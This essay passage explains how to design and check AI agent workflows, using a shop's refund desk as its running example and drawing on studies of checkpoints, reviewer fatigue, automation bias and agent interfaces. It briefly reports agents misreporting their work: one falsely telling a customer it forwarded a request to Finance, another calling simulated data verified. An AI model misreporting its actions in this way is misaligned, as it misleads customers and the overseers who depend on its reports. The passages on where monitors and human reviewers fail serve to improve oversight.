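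A handover can also fail because it never happens. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support task in which the agent may offer a small credit but needs approval from Finance for anything larger. The customer demands far more, and Finance has not approved it. In one of the wrong replies, the agent falsely tells the customer that it has passed the request to Finance. The conversation ends politely and the shop's log shows no problem, but Finance doesn't know about the request. Narrowing the agent's job made this failure possible, since an agent allowed to settle the claim itself would not need to hand it over.

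A list of tools that is too short causes a similar problem. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), agents restricted to a curated set of 83 tools completed only 11.5% to 18.5% of tasks on ServiceNow, a platform for office IT requests, because many tasks needed something not on the list. At a refund desk, cases like these would all go to the clerks.

The shop can look for these problems by counting handovers per completed refund, questions that customers have to answer twice, and errors that first appear in what one step passed to another. Hard cases also go back and forth more, so the counts need a comparison. In *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a case study of one vendor's own system, a request took 7.8 cycles of work and 2.9 human interventions on average, but the medians were 5 and 2. A minority of difficult requests probably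 raised the averages. A fairer test is to merge two neighbouring steps, run the same requests through both versions and compare the finished refunds. If the merged version gets as many right with fewer handovers, the original steps were divided too finely.

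## Placing checkpoints where errors can be caught

The shop can also stop and check the work between any two steps of a refund. The checker can be a program, such as one that compares the refund with the amount on the order. It can also be a second model or a clerk who reads what the agent has done. The shop has to decide where to put the check, what to show the checker and what to do with work that fails.

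### How much a check improves the result

Suppose an agent gets each step of a 50-step job right 99% of the time. If errors are independent, it finishes the whole job correctly 60.5% of the time. Now suppose the work stops for a check every ten steps, and the agent redoes any rejected block until it passes.

A block is right with probability *p*, here 0.99 to the power 10, or 90.4%. If *c* is the catch rate, an attempt is wrong and slips through with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). Rejected attempts drop out, because the agent starts the block again, so the chance that an accepted block is right is

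p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

If the checker catches 90% of wrong blocks, each accepted block is right 98.95% of the time, and all five are right 94.9% of the time. If it catches only half, all five are right 77.3% of the time. The same formula applies to other checkpoint spacings.

| Where the checks go | Success, 90% caught | Success, 50% caught | Steps the agent runs, 90% caught | Checks needed, 90% caught |
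|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60.5% | 60.5% | 50 | 0 |
| Once, at the end | 93.9% | 75.4% | 78 | 1.6 |
| Every ten steps | 94.9% | 77.3% | 55 | 5.5 |
| After every step | 95.1% | 77.7% | 50 | 50 |

Going from one check to fifty adds about one percentage point when the checker catches 90% of errors. Raising the catch rate from 50% to 90% adds about 18 points. So if the catch rate is the same at every checkpoint, checking more often mainly saves the agent from repeating work.

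The share of errors a checkpoint catches depends on where it is placed. A clerk who sees only the finished refund can spot an absurd amount, but can't tell that the agent took the delivery date from the wrong parcel. Some checks also have to happen at a particular point. For example, a check after the payment can't stop the money from leaving.

The calculation assumes that the checker never rejects correct work. Wrong rejections mostly add steps. If the checker wrongly rejects 10% of good blocks, the success rate with a check every ten steps falls only from 94.9% to 94.3%, but the agent runs about 61 steps instead of 55.

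The assumption that retries are independent matters much more. Suppose half of the failing blocks fail because of something in the case, such as an awkwardly worded clause, so that the agent makes the same error on every retry. Success then drops from 94.9% to 76.2%, because the agent keeps submitting the same wrong block and the checker, which misses one error in ten, eventually passes it. If every failure repeats like this, success falls back to 60.5% and the checks only add delay. Voting between samples fails for the same reason when the samples share an error.

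A limit on retries recovers most of the loss. If a person takes over a block after its second rejection and always gets it right, success rises to 93.2%, and the person steps in on about 19% of jobs. The limit is also necessary when the checker is a fixed test, because a test that catches an error once will catch it every time, and without a limit the agent would never finish.

### When to check a whole chain of steps

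*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models how long it takes to check an AI's work. A worker can hand several consecutive steps to an AI and check only the last output, so the check takes the same time however long the chain is. But a longer chain fails more often, and the worker has to prompt and check again after every failure. If one check takes time *t* and the steps succeed with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the expected time is *t* divided by the product of all the *q*s.

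Their example has three steps.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check the AI once | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

Considered separately, the first two steps cost less by hand and only the third is worth giving to the AI, for a total cost of 35.4. Giving the AI all three steps and checking only the final result lowers the total to 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. The AI does the second step even though it fails 70% of the time, because doing that step by hand would require the worker to also do or check the expensive first step.

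I would not copy this arrangement without a very good checker — the model assumes a perfect one.

Nearly three-quarters of attempts at the chain fail, so if the checker missed one wrong result in ten, 22% of the accepted results would be wrong. The estimate also depends on retries being independent. If failures repeated, and the worker did all three steps by hand after one failed attempt, the average cost would be about 33, erasing most of the saving.

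The model assumes the AI's own work costs nothing. Including that cost gives a rough guide for the 50-step job, again assuming perfect checks and independent retries. If a check costs as much as one of the agent's steps, the cheapest evenly spaced schedule is a check every ten steps. If it costs as much as ten steps, the cheapest is a check every 25, and if it costs as much as a hundred, a single check at the end. A cheap program should therefore check the work more often than an expensive person should.

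The order of the steps matters too. In another of Demirer and colleagues' examples, a job has two steps that suit the AI fairly well and two that don't. When the two kinds alternate, the firm does best without any AI, at a cost of 28. When the suitable steps are next to each other, one check can cover both, and the cost falls to about 24. The paper finds a matching pattern in records of business processes, where AI tends to do consecutive steps. The records don't show whether the firms' checks work.

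### Where errors enter and what happens after a rejection

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for where checks would have helped by tracing 95 failed runs back to the earliest mistake that led to each failure. The runs came from six systems in which several agents share a job, and most involved answering questions using web pages and files.

In the larger of the two collections, errors entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and typically took another two-thirds of the run to appear in the output. In 37 of 88 runs, the error came before the step that human annotators had previously marked as decisive, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption.

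In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the mistake before it reached the output. Agents used this evidence in only seven of those runs. In most, they never mentioned it, but in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the response changed the next action but not the assumption behind it. For example, if a refund agent wrongly assumes a parcel never arrived and its card refund is rejected, it might offer store credit instead.

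Restoring an agent to a saved state is often not enough. Wang and colleagues judged that going back to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have hit it again.

The shop could therefore put a check right after the agent identifies the customer, the order and the policy, before it relies on them. After a rejection, the agent should reread the order record instead of its own summary of it. In the study's assessment, an independent judge that read the evidence the agents neglected could have caught 74% of the failures, and checking the agents' beliefs against the live system could have caught 43%. Nobody reran the agents with these controls, so the figures are upper limits on what they might achieve.

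Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs, and the study has no human annotations of the same fields for comparison. Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human-marked decisive step in 59% of the 88 runs, though the two labels mean slightly different things. A bigger limitation for designing checks is that every run had failed. Successful runs may also contain plenty of contradictory evidence, in which case a judge that reacted to all of it would reject a lot of good work. The runs also took place in sandboxes, whereas a refund agent sends real money that can't be recovered by restoring the agent's memory.

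A text search, which does not depend on the annotation, found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs of one system. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A few lines of code could catch this by checking that an agent wrote the answer.

### Rules and second models

Programs are the obvious checkers wherever somebody can write down the rule, since they cost little to run and don't get tired. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules let low-risk actions through, and everything else goes to a person. The sorting depends on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. In the shop, the rules would block a refund larger than the order total, allow an order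 lookup, and send a refund split between a gift card and a credit card to a clerk.

Rules miss cases their writers didn't think of, so some products add a model as a checkpoint between the rules and the person. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes the one in Cursor, a programming tool. A small model reviews actions that need judgement. It can open the relevant files first, because a command that runs a script may be safe or unsafe depending on what the script contains. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and gives the agent a reason, which often lets the agent find a safer route without involving the user. Only about 7% of chats lead to an interruption. These figures show that the checker rarely interrupts users, but they don't measure what share of unsafe actions it catches.

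A second model catches fewer errors if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to share errors, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. In tests on medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even in a fresh context that hid the answer's source. Better agents can also be harder to check. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), weak models often contradict themselves, which a checker can notice, while strong models produce wrong answers that are internally consistent.

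Using a different kind of checker may not fix this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions and found that both kinds tended to be wrong in the same places. In contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on programming tasks.

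The low overlap is encouraging but doesn't show that the errors are independent. If overlap means the share of all errors that both judges make, two independent judges that are each wrong 20% of the time would overlap by 11%. Whether 16% is more than chance depends on how often the judges err. The shop can find out for its own work by giving both the agent and the checker a few hundred old refunds with known answers and counting how many of the agent's errors the checker accepts.

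### How well people catch errors

Human involvement can mean anything from careful review to a click, though many firms treat a person's approval as the strongest check. Anthropic found that a person appeared to be involved in 73% of tool calls, but that figure is an upper bound because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

Experienced Claude Code users let actions run without manual approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. It concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

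That reading is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show how many harmful actions users caught or let through. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also points out that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test it before release.

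Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published six months later, reports a direct test of the older style, in which people approve each action. A research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

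This decline is called approval fatigue. After enough harmless prompts, users approve without reading. In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are harmless, so a high approval rate alone proves little, but the experiment suggests that much of the approval is automatic. By contrast, users reject 39% of Claude's plans. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but people do seem to read plans, which is useful because many errors start there.

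In this experiment, combining the human testers with the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers stopped just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16.

The experiment has limits. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer protecting a live database. Anthropic also sells the classifier. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that the classifier is better than constant confirmation, but notes that it misses 11% of the commands and would like more independent evidence.

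An independent study of a different kind of error found a higher but still low catch rate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 such defects (39%).

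Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, so asking reviewers how sure they were would not have helped much. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Participants with more programming skill also did better, but those with more experience using AI agents did not.

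A visible failure made people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though these numbers are small. A more promising result is that the share of hidden defects people fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions did. Some of that gain may come from practice, but telling clerks which bad refunds they approved is easy enough to try.

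In the 50-step job with a check every ten steps, a catch rate of 13.6% raises success from 60.5% to 64.6%. A catch rate of 39% raises it to 73%, and one of 89% raises it to 94%. Wrong refunds are different from dangerous commands and hidden bugs, so a shop can't use any of these rates for its clerks, but it shouldn't assume they will catch 90% of errors either.

### Why reviewing is hard

The problem is older than AI agents. Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about operators who supervise automated industrial plants, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source of information for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

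Bainbridge also saw a deeper problem, which is that firms automate a decision because the machine makes it better or faster than a person, then ask a person to confirm that the machine is right. Meanwhile, that person loses the skill needed to check it. A clerk who has spent a year approving an agent's refund decisions may no longer know the policy well enough to object. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift, and the shop could similarly have its clerks decide some refunds without the agent.

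Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, makes errors harder to catch at a checkpoint. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. If a clerk can approve a refund with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the shop should expect the clerk to reject fewer of the wrong refunds.

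What the reviewer sees also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A clerk would have the same problem if a prompt showed the name of a payment function instead of "send £45 to a card ending 2210, which did not pay for this order".

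People can still miss errors when they are shown everything an agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. Participants found the standard display of the agent's steps long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

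The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. For refunds, this suggests showing the clerk the order record and the policy clause next to the proposed payment, and showing the agent's account of its reasoning only later.

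Across 4,551 judgements on compliance tasks, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that elaborate records of the process made some model checkers confidently reject correct work, though the records did not make checkers miss more errors. A shop that measures only how many bad refunds its checker stops would not notice that it was also rejecting good ones.

### When all the requests arrive at once

A checker that is good at catching errors can still fail if too much work arrives at once. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. A spike in confirmation requests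 created a backlog, which delayed the cars and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service.

The confirmation rule had worked in smaller outages. Waymo had adopted it early on, out of caution, and had not yet adjusted it to the size of its fleet. Afterwards, Waymo began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark signals with fewer requests for help. The system therefore relies less on remote workers and more on the cars' decisions.

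In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith asks what a car does while it waits for a check. A car that stops in a live traffic lane creates a hazard when the check is delayed. Some of the stopped cars were blocking other Waymo cars, so answering requests in the order they came in might not have cleared the jam. Smith speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have.

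Events that stop many cars at once have continued. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, flooded streets stopped several more, and Waymo again paused its San Francisco service (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

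The shop can run into the same problem at a smaller scale. Suppose a clerk can review 20 refund requests an hour and usually receives 15. Then a courier's tracking system fails, the agent cannot confirm any deliveries, and 60 requests arrive in an hour. The clerk ends that hour 40 behind and, with room for five extra reviews an hour, needs eight more hours to catch up. When one cause can trigger many requests, average workload is a poor guide to how many clerks the shop needs.

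A clerk under that kind of pressure may also start approving without reading. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse. When every action went to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when only 64% of actions were sent. The result follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan acknowledges, and the exact percentages depend on a deliberately difficult set of actions. The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is some evidence that fatigue is real, although they were far from perfect even at the start.

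*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the firm slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or brings in more reviewers. Slowing down is usually safe for refunds, because a customer can wait a day for the money. The shop should still decide in advance which requests go first, and tell customers about the delay so that they don't file the same claim again and lengthen the queue.

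The same framework recommends slipping known errors into the approval queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the machine. The shop can reduce that risk by telling clerks that the queue contains test cases and ensuring that no test refund can be paid out. It needs to plant a fair number of errors, because even if clerks catch 80 of 100, the true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. It should plant some during busy hours, when the catch rate is likely to be lowest.

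## Building interfaces and workplaces that agents can use

Checkpoints catch errors after an agent has made them. A firm can also change the agent's surroundings so that it makes fewer errors, as people did for simple machines long before AI agents existed. A dishwasher, for example, cleans plates without the skills a robot would need to scrub them at a sink. It is a waterproof box with racks that hold each plate where the spray will reach it, so the machine doesn't have to recognise a plate or tell whether it is dirty.

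The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, called adapting the world to machines "enveloping", after the robotics term for the space that a robot can reach. He thought AI research had done very well at reproducing the results of intelligent behaviour and very badly at producing intelligence itself. He argued that machines could cope with a messy, changing world without the real intelligence many people assumed they would need, because people had been changing that world to suit them, first inside appliances and factories and then almost everywhere. He likewise attributed the progress of driverless vehicles to surroundings that had become easier for them.

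That example is out of date. Waymo's cars now carry passengers on city streets that nobody rebuilt for them, so much of the progress must have come from better software. But a firm with a weak machine can still choose between improving the machine and simplifying its surroundings.

Robbins (2019) argues in *AI and the path to envelopment* that a machine should be used only if it is enveloped. Nobody can say exactly why a machine-learning system reached a particular decision, but Robbins considers this acceptable if people know the system's training data, its possible inputs, the boundaries it works within, its function and its possible outputs. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, faces endless new positions but passes easily because it can only produce legal moves. A driverless car also faces endless new situations, but its outputs can kill. So if nobody can limit the inputs, the outputs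 have to be harmless. Robbins concludes that using a machine would be unethical where a safe envelope is too hard to build.

A refund agent that works through a clerk's web browser fails this test because the shop doesn't know what the developer trained the model on, customers can write anything, and the agent can do whatever a clerk can do. The shop can't control the training and has little control over what customers write, but it can limit the agent to a short list of actions with known effects. Robbins adds that an enveloped machine may still be very bad at its job, just as a legal move in Go can lose the game.

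### Why pages made for people cause errors

Suppose the agent uses the same refund page as the clerks. Details of a second parcel are hidden in a closed menu. Two buttons are labeled "Confirm", but one saves a note and the other sends money. The order takes up a few lines of a very long page. Clerks learned all this in their first week, but the agent has to work it out on every run.

Agents usually see a web page either as a screenshot or as text that describes its structure, called the DOM tree. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes problems with both. A screenshot leaves out whatever is inside a closed menu. The DOM tree includes it, along with everything the browser needs to draw the page, and can run to more than a million tokens. At $2 per million tokens, a 20-step task on such pages would cost about $40. Developers also keep changing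 their sites. A redesign changes the screenshot, and a rewrite of the underlying code can change the whole tree without people noticing.

Agents that work from screenshots click by giving pixel coordinates, so a model can pick the right button and still miss it. *WebFovea* (2026) studies this gap between a model's decision and what happens on the page. One workaround it describes is to draw labels over the screenshot so the model can give a label instead of coordinates.

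In *WebRetriever* (2026), a benchmark of 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites, agents succeeded at basic navigation only 21.1% of the time on average. Giving them operating manuals raised this to 29.2%, and the best agent, using the now old Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 45.2%. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) reports that the best score on WebArena, an older test on copies of typical websites, rose from 8.87% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026. People score 78.24%. Agents can now use ordinary pages some of the time, so the case for a separate interface rests on cost and on the failures that remain.

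### What an agent interface changes

An agent interface replaces the page with a list of actions the agent can call by name. For the refund desk, this might involve four changes.

| Problem on the clerk's page | Change | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Two buttons say "Confirm" | Typed actions: each has a name, a description and inputs of a fixed kind | "Refund item" accepts an order number and an item number and nothing else |
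| The second parcel is in a closed menu | Explicit state | The order lookup lists both parcels with their dates, and a timeout gives "lookup failed", not an empty reply |
| The page shows "Something went wrong" | Errors that give the next step | "Item 2 has no delivery date. Check tracking before refunding." |
| A clerk can type any amount and any card | Invalid actions do not exist | There is no field for an amount or a card, because code copies both from the order record |

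Lù and colleagues want something like this for the whole web, which they call an Agentic Web Interface. Many sites already have programming interfaces, or APIs, but these are designed for software developers. They usually offer fewer actions than the page does, and often can't sort a list of products, for example. An agent that holds a key with broad access to a site's internal API may also bypass the password prompts that protect a human user. An Agentic Web Interface could allow more actions than the API but fewer than the page.

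Under the proposal's six principles, the interface should follow a common standard, let people pause and redirect the agent, and protect against malicious agents and content. It should also give the agent only the information it needs, cost little to host and be easy for a site's developers to maintain. Lù and colleagues offer no prototype because they think site owners, researchers and users should work out the design together.

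In *Building the Web for Agents*, Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues (2025) built VOIX, a framework that adds two kinds of tag to a web page's code so that agents can use the page. A tool tag declares an action's name, its inputs and a plain-language description. A context tag states facts the agent may need, such as the current tasks in a to-do app. A browser extension collects the tags and sends them, with the user's request, to the language model the user has chosen. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The extension then passes the call to the page, where the site's own code carries it out.

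The site also never receives the user's conversation, and the model sees only what the site has declared. In a three-day hackathon, 16 developers built a variety of working applications with VOIX. This suggests that VOIX is easy to use, but the event did not measure whether agents make fewer mistakes on such sites.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is more established. Services use its common format to list their tools and the inputs each one takes, so any compatible agent can call them. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) describes MCP as widely used, and its maintainers published a revision in July 2026. NLWeb extends MCP for websites. A site that supports NLWeb accepts requests in ordinary language, such as one for laptops under $1,000, and returns product records in a shared vocabulary.

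It is unclear how widely public websites have adopted tools built for agents. Marro and Torr note that every major AI lab released a web agent or an agent browser in the 18 months before their paper. Those products use pages made for people, and the labs would have had less reason to build them if most sites already offered tools for agents.

### Tools compared with web pages

According to the summary in Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), experiments in 2024 with SWE-agent, an early programming agent, showed that interface details such as the order of tools and the rules for retrying affected results separately from the model. Newer experiments give a better idea of how large these effects are.

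Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, built four simulated online shops with 4,421 product offers and gave agents 91 shopping tasks. Some agents browsed the shops' ordinary pages. Others called MCP tools, asked questions through NLWeb, or searched an index of all four shops and used ready-made functions to buy. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of returned products that were right with the share of right products that the agent returned, and has a maximum of 1. All figures are averages over four models.

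| | Web pages | Search index | MCP | NLWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a specific product | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Find a product from a vague description | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Find the cheapest offer | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Fill the cart and check out | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| All tasks | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Tokens per task | 241,000 | 47,000 | 140,000 | 71,000 |
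| Time per task | 291 s | 50 s | 62 s | 53 s |

The savings in time and tokens are large and hard to dispute, but the gain in accuracy is uneven. It comes mostly from tasks with clear requests and nearly disappears when the agent had to interpret a vague description or find the lowest price. The MCP and NLWeb agents included unsuitable products more often than they missed suitable ones, which Steiner and colleagues attribute to poor reasoning about the requirements. A well-designed tool will still place the order when the agent has chosen the wrong product.

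Even on cart and checkout tasks, the MCP agents' advantage depends on the metric. F1 gives partial credit, but completion rates don't, and they imply that the MCP agents finished 49 of 60 attempts and the browsing agents finished 46. GPT-4.1 completed all 15 of these tasks through web pages but only 11 through MCP, while GPT-5 completed 10 through web pages and 14 through MCP.

The agents in the comparison also differed in their search engines, not just their interfaces. The MCP and NLWeb agents used an index built for searching by meaning, while the browsing agents had to use each shop's ordinary search box. Some of the improvement on search tasks probably comes from the better search engine.

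Shi and colleagues removed this kind of confusion by offering agents the same actions in two forms, as MCP tools and as typed commands, and running both through the same program. They tested six models in three simulated settings: a household, a web shop and a science lab. In the household, the mid-sized model Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with MCP tools and 56.7 with commands, but in the web shop it scored 64.4 with MCP tools and 59.5 with commands. MCP scored higher in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the strongest model overall, scores with the two forms never differed by more than four points.

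Neither form is better in general, and the choice may matter less for a stronger model. That fits the Princeton reliability study, where changing data formats did little harm to most models. A firm with a small, cheap model should try both.

When a call fails, an agent often rethinks the whole decision, even though only the wording of the call was wrong. In the same experiment, Shi and colleagues had the model commit to an action before writing the call. If the call failed, the model could change only the wording. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised scores in all six combinations of setting and interface, by between 0.8 and 9.0 points. A refund agent that correctly decided to refund item 2 but mistyped the order number could then fix the number without reconsidering the refund.

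An agent may also ignore the tools it has. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a study of one software task, agents used the attached MCP tools exclusively in only 6 of 21 runs. Prompting them to do so didn't work, but removing the alternative did. Two of the harnesses didn't support MCP and completed every run in the main comparison with ordinary commands. The service in that study already had a good command-line program, so the result is weak evidence about services without one.

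### Whether instruction files help

Writing instructions for the agent takes much less work than building tools. Programming teams put them in a file, usually called AGENTS.md, that the agent reads at the start of each session. The file typically describes how the code is organised, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public code repositories have such a file, and AI companies recommend using one.

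*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written these files, and on 300 tasks from better-known repositories without them. Compared with having no file, files written by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on one set of tasks and 2 on the other, while files written by developers raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the model-written files raised costs by 20% and 23%.

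The agents did pay attention to the files. When a file mentioned a package tool called uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code. But overviews of the repository, which are often included, did not help agents find the relevant files sooner.

Khatri ran a smaller study with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 17 tasks. Each agent worked with no file, with the full file in its prompt, or with a set of reference pages that it could look up. In that order, the success rates were 53%, 56% and 56% for Claude, and 59%, 57% and 53% for Codex with GPT-5.5. With so few tasks, the study would have missed even a 30-point effect 43% of the time, so the null result is weak evidence by itself. Khatri's more persuasive finding is that in near misses, the agents had failed at the engineering and not for lack of a fact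 that the file could have supplied.

One narrow instruction did seem to matter. The file in one repository included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning and 2.44 times with the file in its prompt. It also finished about a quarter sooner with the file, though it solved no more tasks. Khatri calls this result exploratory because it rests on a handful of tasks and Codex showed no such speed-up. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a permanent instruction file should justify the permanent burden it adds, and that short rules that prevent a known failure are most likely to do so.

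At the refund desk, this is a reason not to paste the whole staff handbook into the agent's prompt. A line such as "the courier's dates are in UTC" is more likely to be worth including.

### OpenAI's experiment with a codebase built for agents

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI built a workplace around an agent. The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and wrote no code by hand. Codex wrote the product, its tests, its documentation and the first instruction file. After five months, the repository held about a million lines of code. Three engineers, later seven, had directed Codex through roughly 1,500 merged changes, and hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

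Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo blames on the environment rather than the model. When Codex failed, the engineers asked what it was missing and had Codex build that, instead of just telling it to try again.

Codex couldn't see decisions that the team had made in chat threads or shared documents, so the team moved them into the repository. The team tried putting instructions in a single large file, but it crowded out the task, went out of date and was hard to check. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that serves as a table of contents for a folder of design documents, plans and specifications. Automated checks look for missing links and stale pages, and an agent that runs regularly proposes corrections.

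The team also set the architecture early and enforced it with programs. Each part of the product has the same layers in the same order, and code in one layer may depend only on certain other layers. A linter, a program that checks code against rules, rejects code that breaks this structure. Its error messages include instructions for the agent on how to fix the problem. Lopopolo says a team would normally put off such a strict structure until it had hundreds of engineers.

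Finally, the engineers let Codex see the effects of its work. It can start a separate copy of the application for each change, operate it through a browser, take screenshots and search that copy's logs and performance measurements. Codex can then test for itself whether it has met an instruction such as "make the service start in under 800 milliseconds". Single Codex runs regularly lasted more than six hours.

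Codex copied patterns from the repository, including bad ones, so for a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up. When that couldn't keep pace with the agent, the engineers wrote their preferences down as mechanical rules and set background agents to look for violations and propose small fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Human testing became the bottleneck as the volume of code grew. The team gave most of the reviewing to other agents and let changes through with few blocking checks, reasoning that fixing mistakes later would slow them down less than waiting. Lopopolo admits that this would be irresponsible in a team that produced less.

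The account gives no measure of how often Codex was wrong. Lines of code and merged changes measure output, the tenfold saving is the team's own estimate, and nobody built the same product in an ordinary repository for comparison. Böckeler (2026), a software engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, observes in *Harness Engineering* that the team's safeguards mostly protect the internal quality of the code, and that the account doesn't explain how the team verified that the product does what it should. She also points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain software.

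Codex can now take some features from a single prompt to a merged change, but Lopopolo cautions that this depends on the repository's particular structure and tools and "should not be assumed to generalize without similar investment". The team also doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over several years. A firm can still borrow individual practices, since a linter whose error messages explain why code was rejected is useful whether or not the tenfold figure is right.

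### Making an error rarer or making it impossible

Most of the experiments above measure average success. A clearer page or a better-worded tool may cut the refund agent's payments to the wrong card from five in a thousand to two in a thousand. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would again take about 3,000 error-free trials, and a new model or an unusual customer could bring the error back.

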